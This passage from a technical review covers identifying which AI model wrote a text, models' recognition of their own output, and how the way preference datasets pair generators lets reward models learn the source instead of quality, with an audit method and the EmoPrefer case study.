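The best models of late 2026 do much better. Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 texts from 34 models, made by 11 labs and released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote short stories, news articles and op-eds, using the same 25 prompts per genre as the other models. The median length was about 2,000 words for stories, 870 for news articles and 1,000 for op-eds.

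They then gave each text to five models, here called detectors, without tools, examples or a candidate list. Each detector had to name the lab (such as Anthropic), the model family (Claude Opus) and the exact model (Claude Opus 5.5). Before answering, it had to list the features it noticed, quote a passage for each, name the model each feature suggested, and weigh the evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each of the three levels, with the lab results also split by who made the generator.

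| Detector | Lab, all texts | Lab, for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Lab, for the other eight labs' texts | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

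Chance level is not obvious without a candidate list, but always answering "Google" would have named the right lab for 14.7% of the texts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored lower than that and answered Anthropic or OpenAI for 99% of the texts. Sol gave one of those two answers for 93%, yet it was about as good as Fable at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, so naming the lab seems to take further knowledge.

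The other three detectors almost always recognized text from the three biggest labs, even when a new model wrote it. Opus named the right lab for 95% of Sol's texts and 99% of Argon's, although both models came out after Opus. On op-eds from the three labs, it named the right lab for 99.1% of texts in English and 98.2% in seven other languages. Trained classifiers lost far more accuracy when the language changed.

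These results don't show how well the method works on short responses, because only 29 of the 973 texts from the three labs had fewer than 500 words. Fable got only two of the 973 wrong, and these were 521 and 525 words long, but two errors are too few to show whether length affects accuracy.

For the other eight labs, Fable's accuracy ranged from 92% for Mistral to 2% for MiniMax, with Moonshot at 57% and xAI at 5%. It attributed many of the texts it didn't recognize to Anthropic or OpenAI, which makes those two answers unreliable. Fable named Anthropic for 99.3% of Claude's texts, but it was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic. It was right 39% of the time when it named OpenAI and 79% of the time when it named one of the other eight labs.

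The low figures for Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the mix of texts, because 21 of the 34 generators came from the other eight labs. If an investigator already knew that the generator came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, Fable's answer would almost always be right.

Naming the exact version works only for older models. Fable named the exact version for 64% of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by the 24 models from 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead. Fable's June 2026 knowledge cutoff explains only part of this, because eight of the 24 models came out before June. A model probably has to be public for some time before enough of its writing, labelled with its name, reaches other models' training data.

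The detectors also reported how confident they were in the full identification, including the version. On the three big labs' texts, Fable most often reported a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, and it named the right lab in all 573 of those cases.

### How the detectors describe each lab's style

Desai and colleagues used the explanations to build a profile of each lab's writing. They split the explanations into single observations, had Opus 5.5 group those that made the same point, and counted how often each detector cited each trait. Fable, Opus and Argon gave largely similar descriptions:

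| Model family | Content and tone | Punctuation and layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details, likes aphorisms | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list, one-line paragraphs in stories |
| Claude | Treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit, ends quietly | Spaces around dashes |
| Gemini | Piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, invents named sources and quotations in news articles | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

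A trait that a model cites in its explanation didn't necessarily influence its answer. When Opus judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text, it sometimes argued that the writer must be human because the text contained an early date. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts, Opus changed its verdicts no more often than when they ran the same prompt twice. Sol and DeepSeek also produced detailed profiles of GPT's writing, but they cited the traits in those profiles more often for other labs' texts than for GPT's own. The profiles are useful for generating hypotheses about which traits identify a model, but researchers would still have to test them.

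### Why Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 look like Claude

Fable, Opus and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may have inherited Claude's style through distillation. But both came out after Fable's knowledge cutoff, so the detectors may also have failed to recognize them and guessed a familiar name. Desai and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

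First, Fable named Moonshot for 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6's, but for none of K3's. If K3 still wrote like its predecessors, Fable should have recognized at least some of its texts, just as it recognized new models from the three big labs. (Ko and colleagues' system had assigned most of K2.6's texts to Claude, but Moonshot wasn't among its options.) The comparison with earlier releases doesn't work for GLM-5.3, because Fable recognized few texts from any GLM model.

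The traits cited in the explanations help interpret the results for both models. Opus and Argon also attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude (88% and 93%), but they cited far fewer of Claude's traits there than in K3's texts, so "Claude" looks like a fallback answer for K2. In the texts by K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors noted Claude's dry wit, and Argon also noted the spaced dashes. This evidence is limited because the same detector supplied both the answer and the reasons for it.

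Desai and colleagues therefore also measured style without the detectors, using Burrows' Delta, a measure of stylistic distance from 2002. They counted 166 features in each text, namely the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and layout. They converted each count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average. The distance between models A and B is then

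(1/166) Σ |z_A − z_B|,

where z_A and z_B are the two models' average z-scores on a feature and the sum runs over all features. With just two features, a model that scores 1.2 and −0.5 is 0.15 away from one that scores 1.0 and −0.4, and 1.55 away from one that scores −0.8 and 0.6.

By this measure, K3 and GLM-5.3 are both closest to a Claude model, at a distance of 0.21 to 0.24. Two random halves of one model's texts are about 0.2 apart. Earlier Kimi and GLM releases were at least 0.27 from their nearest match among the three big labs' models. Across all the generators from the other eight labs, the detectors attributed more of a model's texts to Claude when its style was closer to Claude relative to GPT, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

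The detectors mostly attributed MiniMax M2.5 to Claude but its successor, M3, to GPT. A detector that always defaulted to the same name would have treated both releases alike. On news and op-eds, the stylistic distances also shifted from Claude toward GPT.

The resemblance could still come from the dense style that recent models from several labs share. To check this, Desai and colleagues computed six measures of that style, such as how often a text puts three or more nouns in a row, and removed the part of each feature that these measures predicted. K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in all three genres. But K3's shift toward Claude shrank to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%, so the shared style may account for about half of K3's shift.

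The similarity to Claude is therefore real, but style alone can't show how it arose. The case for distillation also depends on outside reports, which Desai and colleagues cite. US agencies reported that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, reported that Zhipu ran a 17-day campaign to collect Claude's outputs in June and July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out in August.

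### Do models recognize their own text?

Desai and colleagues found little sign that models are especially good at identifying their own writing. Opus named Anthropic for 83.8% of the texts it had written itself, its lowest score on any model from the three big labs. Fable named Anthropic for 97.3% of the same texts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't name DeepSeek for any of its own texts. Only Sol did best on its own lab's texts, but it answered "OpenAI" for 71% of all texts, which would raise its score on OpenAI's texts even if it couldn't recognize them.

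Asking a model directly whether it wrote something doesn't work much better. Barkhordar and Thapa (*Style, Not Self*, 2026) showed five models short Python programs, a third of which the model had written itself. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of its own programs that a model accepted and the share of others' programs that it rejected. A model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 50%. Scores were between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and programming benchmark. GPT-5 never claimed a program, so it was right on more than 60% of them without showing any ability to recognize its own.

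In a second test, each model saw one of its own programs next to another model's and had to pick its own. Most models tended to pick the longer and better documented program, so accuracy depended almost entirely on whether that program was their own. A model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often its program was the longer one.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit in a wider range of texts, including summaries and conversations. Models tended to claim whichever text they considered better as their own. To separate this from real recognition, the researchers estimated how accurately each model would pick out its own text against an opponent with the same Chatbot Arena rating. In paired comparisons, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, so most models seem to have some ability to recognize their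 own text. Accuracy was usually higher with two texts to compare than with one, and it varied with the type of text, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), seven of 25 models recognized their own messages. When asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for others'. The results were unrelated to the models' scores on a graduate-level science benchmark, so models may not get better at recognizing their own messages as they improve in general.

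A model can also respond differently to its own text without being asked who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's output has lower entropy after text it wrote than after another model's text, meaning that its probability is concentrated on fewer next tokens. Its answers to direct questions may therefore understate how much information it has about the source.

### When to prompt and when to train

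People are much worse at this task than trained classifiers. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that when Sun and the other researchers tried to tell two models apart themselves, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their classifier was right 97% of the time with five models. The researchers may not have practiced much, though, and the people in the image-caption study, who had seen examples first, did better.

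Prompting a frontier model makes sense when an investigator has no example texts, or wants to know which big lab's model wrote a long text. It needs no retraining when a lab releases a new version. Opus's results on Sol and Argon are well above the 84.3% that Ko and colleagues reached on new versions. However, the texts in Ko and colleagues' test had at most 220 words and included other model families, so the figures don't show that prompting is the better method.

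A trained classifier is the better choice when the candidates are known and examples of their writing are available, especially for telling versions of a model apart or when some candidates are open-weight models. It is also much cheaper on a large dataset. In the human-or-AI test, Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, and Desai and colleagues ran Fable on only a small sample because of the cost.

Training a classifier also protects against wrong assumptions about a model's style. Barkhordar and Thapa told GPT-5.3-Codex that Claude Opus 4.6 had written one of two programs and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the other, and asked which was Claude's. It was right only 7.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It could evidently tell the two styles apart but swapped their names. It usually attributed the program with a docstring, a short description of what the code does, to Claude. That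 would have been right for Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote docstrings in 98% of its solutions, but Opus 4.6 wrote them in only 7 of 257. Choosing the program without a docstring would have been right 98.4% of the time, and a classifier can learn such a rule from a few labelled examples.

Trained classifiers also found cues that the prompted models missed. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, docstrings and type annotations and renamed the local variables, a logistic regression on short runs of characters still distinguished GPT-5's programs from other models' with 93% to 96% accuracy. No prompted model scored above 58% on those pairs. However, the prompted models were older than Desai's best detectors, and most programs had fewer than 20 lines.

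## How the choice of generators ties preference labels to their source

Classifiers can usually tell which model wrote a response, but that alone doesn't distort a reward model. A reward model favors responses for their source only if three conditions hold:

1. The text reveals which generator wrote each response.
2. Knowing the generators helps to predict which response has the label "chosen".
3. The reward model learns to use source cues when it scores responses.

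Attribution studies establish only the first condition. The second depends on how developers build their preference pairs, and testing the third requires a trained reward model. When all three hold, the source is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training label but is not what the label is supposed to measure.

Suppose that generators A and B both respond to every prompt, and annotators choose A's response half the time. Even a classifier that always recognizes A's response could then only guess which response the annotators chose. More generally, let w be the share of pairs that A wins, and let a be a classifier's accuracy at telling which of the two responses is A's. Predicting that A's response won is correct if the classifier is right and A won, or if the classifier is wrong and A lost. As long as the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to who won, the probability of this is

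aw + (1 − a)(1 − w) = ½ + ½(2a − 1)(2w − 1).

The table gives the resulting accuracy at predicting the label, in percent.

| Accuracy at recognizing A | A wins 50% | A wins 65% | A wins 80% | A wins 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 53 | 56 | 60 |
| 75% | 50 | 57.5 | 65 | 75 |
| 97% | 50 | 64 | 78 | 97 |

Even near-perfect attribution doesn't help predict the preference label if the two generators win equally often, but if one always wins, predicting the label is the same task as recognizing the source.

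### Always choosing the stronger model

The simplest way to build preference pairs is to have a strong model write every chosen response and a weaker model write every rejected one. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel's Orca DPO dataset uses GPT-4 for the chosen responses and LLaMA 13B for the rejected ones. Nobody compares the two responses, so the label only records which model wrote the text.

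Argilla's *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo* describes a later check of these labels. Argilla, which makes data-annotation software, had GPT-4 Turbo score both responses in all 12,859 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo scored the rejected response higher in about 2,000 pairs and the two equally in about 4,000, so its scores agreed with only slightly more than half of the labels. It may also have scored the chosen responses too high, because they came from a model made by the same company.

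Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue for fixed pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They claim that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it could write better ones itself. They pair responses from two models in the same family, such as Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and always label the larger model's response as preferred. An 8B model trained with DPO on these pairs averaged 63.4% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 63.0% when trained on an existing dataset with responses from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, which had cost about $10,000.

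GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs, which they take as evidence that size is a good stand-in for quality. But it also means that source predicts the labels in this dataset better than quality does, since a reward model that judged exactly as GPT-4o does would match 80.5% of them, while one that recognized the larger model would match them all.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of this family of open models applied the same rule to 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, both with their written reasoning. Judge-ranked pairs would have required a varied pool of models, and few open models shared their reasoning at the time. The developers also removed chosen responses that mentioned other AI developers but left the rejected ones unfiltered, so such a mention is now a sign of a rejected response.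 *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model trained on the same dataset.

### Ranking responses from a pool of models

In the other common design, many models write responses and a judge decides which are better. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* this way, using about 64,000 prompts and a pool of 17 models. They drew four models at random for each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the four responses together for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers who turn these scores into pairs typically take the best response as chosen and one of the other three as rejected.

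Cui and colleagues tried to keep style from predicting quality by including several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Responses in a similar style would then sometimes win and sometimes lose. This should help, although different sizes of a model don't write identically. Sun and colleagues' classifiers told pairs of Qwen2.5 sizes apart with 63% to 86% accuracy.

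Models in a pool can still differ widely in quality. UltraFeedback's pool of 17 models includes GPT-4 as well as Alpaca 7B and Pythia 12B, and GPT-4 presumably beats those two nearly every time. A reward model could still use the source to predict preferences by learning a rough ranking of all 17 models. That is harder than learning to recognize one consistent winner, but it may be feasible, since Min and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of 25 models wrote a response 79.2% of the time.

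The judge can strengthen the link between source and label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI judges favor long responses, certain formatting and text that resembles their own. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback and also wrote some of them. The link persists with human judges, at least when the generators differ widely in quality. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that the generators' identities alone predict 74.1% to 78.2% of human preferences in video benchmarks.

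### Sampling one model twice

If one model writes both responses in a pair with the same settings, the source can't predict the label, but length or headings still can if the judge favors them. Wang and colleagues list two safety datasets of this kind: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, written mostly by a single 52B model, and BeaverTails, written by Alpaca 7B. In their own version, the model they want to train writes several responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model picks the best and the worst.

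When one model writes both responses, they may differ little in quality. Geng and colleagues compared 21 datasets, each generated by a different pair of Qwen2.5 models, and found that DPO generally worked better as the average difference in quality grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Picking the best and worst of several samples widens the difference, but pairing a strong model with a weak one takes less compute to get a large difference. Developers therefore have a practical reason to choose this design, which ties labels most closely to their source.

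### How much a single habit reveals

Curci and colleagues worked out how well one stylistic habit predicts the label when the same two generators write every pair. Take a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response contains headers. Let p_c be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have headers, and p_r the share for the rejected generator. A simple predictor picks the response with headers, and flips a coin if both or neither have them. Its accuracy is

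P(only chosen has headers) + ½ P(both or neither) = ½ + ½ [P(only chosen) − P(only rejected)].

If the generators write independently, the two probabilities in the brackets are p_c(1 − p_r) and p_r(1 − p_c), and their difference is p_c − p_r. When the rejected generator uses headers more often, the predictor should pick the response without them. The general result is therefore

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

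The result holds without the independence assumption that Curci and colleagues make in their proof, because pairs in which both responses have headers count equally toward p_c and p_r and so cancel out.

Suppose that 70% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses have headers, independently of each other. Only the chosen response has them in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. In the remaining 38%, both or neither have them. A predictor that picks the response with headers, and guesses at random when they don't differ, is right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs.

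Combining several habits improves accuracy. If a second feature has the same frequencies as the first and is independent of it, picking the response with more of the two features is right 84.5% of the time. With three such features, accuracy is 89.8%. Real habits overlap, since a model that often uses headers probably also often uses lists, so each additional one usually helps less than this. Seeing both responses also improves accuracy, because with two features, a classifier judging from a single response whether it was the chosen one would be right only 77.5% of the time.

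To see how large such differences are in practice, Curci and colleagues took the prompts of a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and had several fixed pairs of models respond to them. They then compared the lengths of the responses:

| Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Chosen response is longer (%) | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 723 |
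| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7 | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5 | 524 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 47.7 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 43.8 | −8 |
| Original dataset (pool and judge) | | 55.3 | 64 |

Always picking the longer response would reproduce over 80% of the labels for the Gemma and Qwen pairs, but it would be useless for the OLMo pairs. How well length predicts the labels therefore depends on which generators are in the fixed pair.

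Formatting can reveal the label even when length doesn't. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues trained a logistic regression on eleven formatting features, such as bold text and the symbols around the final answer. They tested two fixed pairs, including an OLMo 2 pair whose responses were almost equal in length. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random "chosen" response above a random "rejected" one, was 83% for one pair and 100% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

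Surface features may predict the label partly because they reflect quality. A small model may fail to follow a required answer format, and preferring the response that follows it would then be correct. Curci and colleagues argue that both models would use a required format, so it couldn't separate them, but this assumes that the small model follows it. Longer responses may also be more complete. The figures show how easily surface features predict the label, but not how much of the prediction is unrelated to quality.

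### Habits that cancel out across topics

A feature can seem harmless in a dataset as a whole and still predict the label within each kind of prompt. Curci and colleagues show that the same formula holds for any group of prompts D, such as mathematics or coding problems:

accuracy within D = ½ + ½ |p_c(D) − p_r(D)|.

In a hypothetical dataset, half of the prompts ask for advice and half ask for code. The chosen generator uses headers in 60% of its advice responses and 20% of its coding responses, and the rejected generator's rates are reversed. Each uses headers 40% of the time overall, so the formula gives 50% for the full dataset, but it gives 70% within either half. A reward model reads the prompt along with the response, so it could learn to reward headers in advice and penalize them in code.

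An auditor who compares only the overall frequencies would miss this. Adding more prompts of the same kinds wouldn't help, because each generator would respond to them in the same way as before.

### When a pool removes the bias

In a pool, the generators change from pair to pair. Curci and colleagues show that the accuracy of a single feature then depends on the average difference:

accuracy = ½ + ½ |average of (p_c − p_r) over all pairs|.

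Suppose again that generator A uses headers in 70% of its responses and B in 20%. The expected difference in header use between the winner and the loser is 0.5 when A wins and −0.5 when B wins. If each wins half the time, the average is zero and headers don't help predict the winner. If A wins 80% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, and headers predict the winner with 65% accuracy.

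To conclude that the accuracy falls all the way to 50%, Curci and colleagues must assume that the judge responds only to quality and that the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. They acknowledge that the second assumption may fail, for instance if stronger models tend to write longer responses, and that a larger pool wouldn't necessarily fix this.

The assumption is even harder to defend for combinations of features that identify a model. Each of GPT-4's habits may be arbitrary, but if GPT-4 writes better responses than most models in the pool, sounding like GPT-4 is correlated with quality. The source can therefore help predict the label even when individual habits are nearly useless for doing so. Only a pool whose generators are similar in strength, or whose strong and weak generators share a style, would avoid this correlation.

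Curci and colleagues also built a pool without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores, drew two models from different tiers for each prompt, and always preferred the response from the higher tier. Anyone who knew which model wrote each response could predict every label, just as with a fixed pair. But the middle tier's habits appear in both chosen and rejected responses, and each tier mixes the habits of three models, so a single habit should predict the label less reliably. Three of the four models they trained had better average results with this pool than with fixed pairs.

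### How the loss rewards recognizing the source

Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so anything that separates chosen from rejected responses can lower the loss. Suppose that a reward model ignores quality and simply gives A's responses s points more than B's. If A wrote every chosen response, the Bradley-Terry loss on each pair is

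−log σ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)),

which approaches zero as s grows. If A wins only 80% of the pairs, a large s becomes costly on the other 20%:

| Points for being A's (s) | Average loss if A always wins | Average loss if A wins 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.007 |

Knowing the source is therefore enough to solve the training task completely on fixed pairs. In the mixed dataset, source alone can lower the loss only to 0.500, at s = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and any further improvement has to come from other information.

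The gradient shows what this does to learning about quality. Let m be the difference between the chosen and the rejected response's scores. For any weight θ in the reward model, the gradient of the loss is

−σ(−m) × ∂m/∂θ.

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when m is about zero, and 0.0067 when m reaches 5. Once the source alone brings m to 5 for a pair, that pair updates every weight about 75 times more weakly than at the start, including the weights that could learn to detect errors or missing steps.

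In the mixed dataset with s = 1.39, the factor is 0.2 for the pairs that A won and 0.8 for those it lost. The pairs that A lost are counter-prior pairs, in which the usual winner's response is labeled "rejected". Fixed pairs contain no such examples. Each counter-prior pair counts four times as much as an ordinary pair, and recognizing A does not help to get it right.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. Consider a toy reward model that gives a response u points if A wrote it and v points per unit of quality. A's response is always labeled as preferred, but it is one unit better than B's in only 80% of pairs and one unit worse in the rest, roughly the split that GPT-4o's verdicts suggest for Geng and colleagues' data. If the model scored only quality, v would settle at 1.39. When it scores both, v settles at about 0.69 while u keeps growing as training continues, so quality counts for less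 and less relative to source.

A developer might not notice, because such a reward model would be very accurate on held-out pairs from the same two generators. But when the developer later uses it to train a language model, all the responses it scores come from that model, so its scores would depend partly on how much each response resembles A's.

The same reasoning applies to DPO, which can strongly amplify a consistent difference in style. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two, and the average number of headings in its own responses rose from 5.9 to 81.1. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the number barely changed.

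At the start of training, the gradient is as strong for quality as for source, and a network might learn quality first if it is easier to detect. Wang and colleagues found that the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, but fell slowly when that model wrote both. They took the rapid fall as evidence that the model had learned superficial differences, but GPT-4o's responses may also have been so much better that quality alone made them easy to tell apart.

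Some evidence suggests that reward models rely on source cues, but it has other possible explanations. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on different sets of pairs for the same prompts. Pairs that always preferred Qwen3 32B's response to Qwen3 0.6B's raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.100, while random pairs from a pool of 30 models, labelled by an AI judge, raised it by 0.278. Yet with DPO, the fixed Qwen pairs gave the best average result of all the methods compared. They attribute the Qwen pairs' poor reward-model score to a lack of diversity. Reliance on source cues would also fit that score, but the two datasets also differ in how the labels were assigned and in how many kinds of response they contain.

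## Measuring how far a preference dataset's labels follow the generator

How well the source predicts the labels is a property of the dataset, so a developer can measure it before training a reward model. The main figure is the generator-only baseline, the accuracy of a predictor that knows which two generators wrote a pair but never reads their responses. A full audit has six steps:

1. Find out which generator wrote each response, from the dataset's records or, failing that, with a classifier.
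2. For each pair of generators, count how often each one wins.
3. On held-out data, predict that the usual winner of each pairing wins again. The accuracy of this rule is the generator-only baseline.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from style features alone, such as length, headings and bold text.
5. Compare both figures with a reward model's accuracy on the same held-out pairs.
6. Report the reward model's accuracy separately for counter-prior pairs, in which the usual winner lost.

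### Computing the generator-only baseline

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs for each pairing of generators A, B and C. A wins 90% of its pairs against C and 70% against B, while B and C beat each other equally often.

| Pairing | Win rate of the usual winner | Correct predictions | Counter-prior pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| A and B | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| B and C | 50% | 50 | 50 |
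| Total | | 210 of 300 | 90 of 300 |

The generator-only baseline is 70%. In general, the baseline is the sum of qw over all pairings, where q is the pairing's share of the dataset and w is the share of those pairs that its usual winner wins. A reward model with 68% accuracy on this dataset would be less accurate than always picking the usual winner in each of the three pairings.

The win rates have to come from different pairs than the ones used for testing. If two evenly matched generators are compared in only four pairs, the one that does better wins 69% of those pairs on average. A dataset with many rare pairings could therefore have a high baseline through luck alone.

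An auditor with too few comparisons for each pairing could instead give each generator a single strength score, as Chatbot Arena's leaderboard does. But in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that among 1.8 million Arena votes, those between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as single scores predict, and those between two sizes from the same model generation were 1.26 times as decisive. Preference datasets often pair related models, so a table of pairings is safer where there is enough data.

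If the auditor has to infer the generators, the classifier's mistakes pull the baseline toward 50%.

### Comparing it with style and with a reward model

A style-only classifier can score well either because annotators like a feature or because the feature reveals the generator. Adding the generators' identities to the classifier helps to separate these two explanations. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did this with about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena that works like Chatbot Arena. When a response's lead over its rival in bold text was one standard deviation larger, its odds of winning were 29% higher, but only 11% higher once the statistical model included each generator's identity. More than half of the apparent effect of bold text therefore came from differences between generators.

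Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model relies on the source of a response. In the example above, one reward model might be right on 96% of the 210 ordinary pairs and 16% of the 90 counter-prior pairs, while another might be right on 72% of each. Both have an overall accuracy of 72%, but the first mostly reproduces the ranking of the generators.

The counter-prior pairs also need a breakdown by pairing. In the example, 50 of the 90 are between B and C, which have no usual winner, so those 50 can't show whether the reward model favors a usual winner.

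### The EmoPrefer audit

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete published audit of this kind. It covers EmoPrefer, a dataset of AI-written descriptions of the emotions in video clips. Annotators compared two descriptions of each clip and chose the more accurate one. The paper mainly studies the dataset's second release, which has seven generators and one annotator per pair. The two descriptions in a pair always come from different generators. The paper excludes 471 pairs that annotators judged equal, leaving 1,625.

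A logistic regression on TF-IDF features identified the generator of 99.5% of the descriptions, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The generators' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Length doesn't fully explain this spread, since the wordiest generator won only 63% of its pairs. Always picking the description whose generator had the higher win rate in the training data matched 66% of the labels.

Yang and colleagues then compared simple probes that never received the text or the video with fine-tuned 7B models, which they call judges. The table gives weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the first and second descriptions, weighted by how often each was preferred. Length-matched pairs differ in length by less than 15%.

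| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Length-matched pairs (310) | Counter-prior pairs (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generators only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generators | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text, 12 frames and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Audio-visual judge without fine-tuning | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |
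| Content score, text only | 50.5 | 50.5 | 52.9 |

The probe with length and generator identity scored 65.8, close to the 66.8 of the fine-tuned judge that had the video. Nearly all of the probe's score came from identity. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the generators' names and retrained the generator-only probe, its score fell from 65.5 to 47.3. Swapping the two names in each test pair reversed 45% of the combined probe's decisions, and swapping the lengths reversed 32%.

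Access to the video made no detectable difference. On the length-matched pairs, the text-only judge was right on 38 that the audio-visual judge got wrong, and the reverse happened on 37. A small benefit could still have gone unnoticed with only 310 pairs.

The paper's summary reports that the trained judges picked the usual winner on 63% to 80% of counter-prior pairs, but the range in its detailed results is slightly wider. The text judge picked the usual winner on 79.7% of these pairs, three audio-visual judges on 69% to 73%, and a judge that wrote out its reasoning first on 59%. That last judge picked the usual winner least often, but its overall score was only 59.7.

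### What was left without source and length

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from a reward model. They adapted a method called ODIN, which splits the score into three parts,

r = r_C + r_L + r_G,

for content, length and generator. Besides the Bradley-Terry loss, training minimized

|ρ(r_C, ℓ)| + |ρ(r_C, π)| − ρ(r_L, ℓ) − ρ(r_G, π),

where ρ is the correlation within a batch of examples, ℓ is the length of a description and π is its generator's win rate. The first two terms penalize any correlation of the content score with length or source. The last two reward the other parts for absorbing those correlations. A further term discouraged overlap between the weights of the content part and those of the other two. After training, the researchers discarded r_L and r_G and ranked descriptions by r_C alone.

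This content score was close to chance, at 50.5, and ranked the usual winner higher on 48% of counter-prior pairs. The same text model without the correlation penalty scored 61.3. In an audio-visual version, the content score reached 46.2 and ranked the usual winner higher on 42% of counter-prior pairs, so it was slightly biased against the usual winner rather than unaffected by the source.

The near-chance result doesn't prove that the labels reflect only style, because the penalty may also remove real quality, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If some generators write more accurate descriptions, a score that measures accuracy will correlate with their win rates, and training will penalize it for that correlation.

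### A perfect judge can also favor the usual winner

Siding with the usual winner on most counter-prior pairs looks like strong evidence of a shortcut, but wrong labels can produce the same pattern. Suppose that the usual winner's response is really better in 90% of pairs, and that annotators pick the worse response in a random 30% of pairs. The labels then favor the usual winner in

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

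of pairs, the same share as in EmoPrefer. The other 34% are counter-prior pairs, and most of them (0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the dataset) are annotation errors. A perfect judge would side with the usual winner on 27/34, or 79%, of the counter-prior pairs and agree with only 70% of all labels. EmoPrefer's text judge has similar figures.

That judge can't have been perfect, because it never had the video that annotators were supposed to check the descriptions against. At most, it could have learned which kinds of description tend to be accurate, which is close to learning which generators are good. But when a judge does have the information it needs, the counter-prior results alone can't show whether it relied on a shortcut or correctly judged pairs that were mislabeled.

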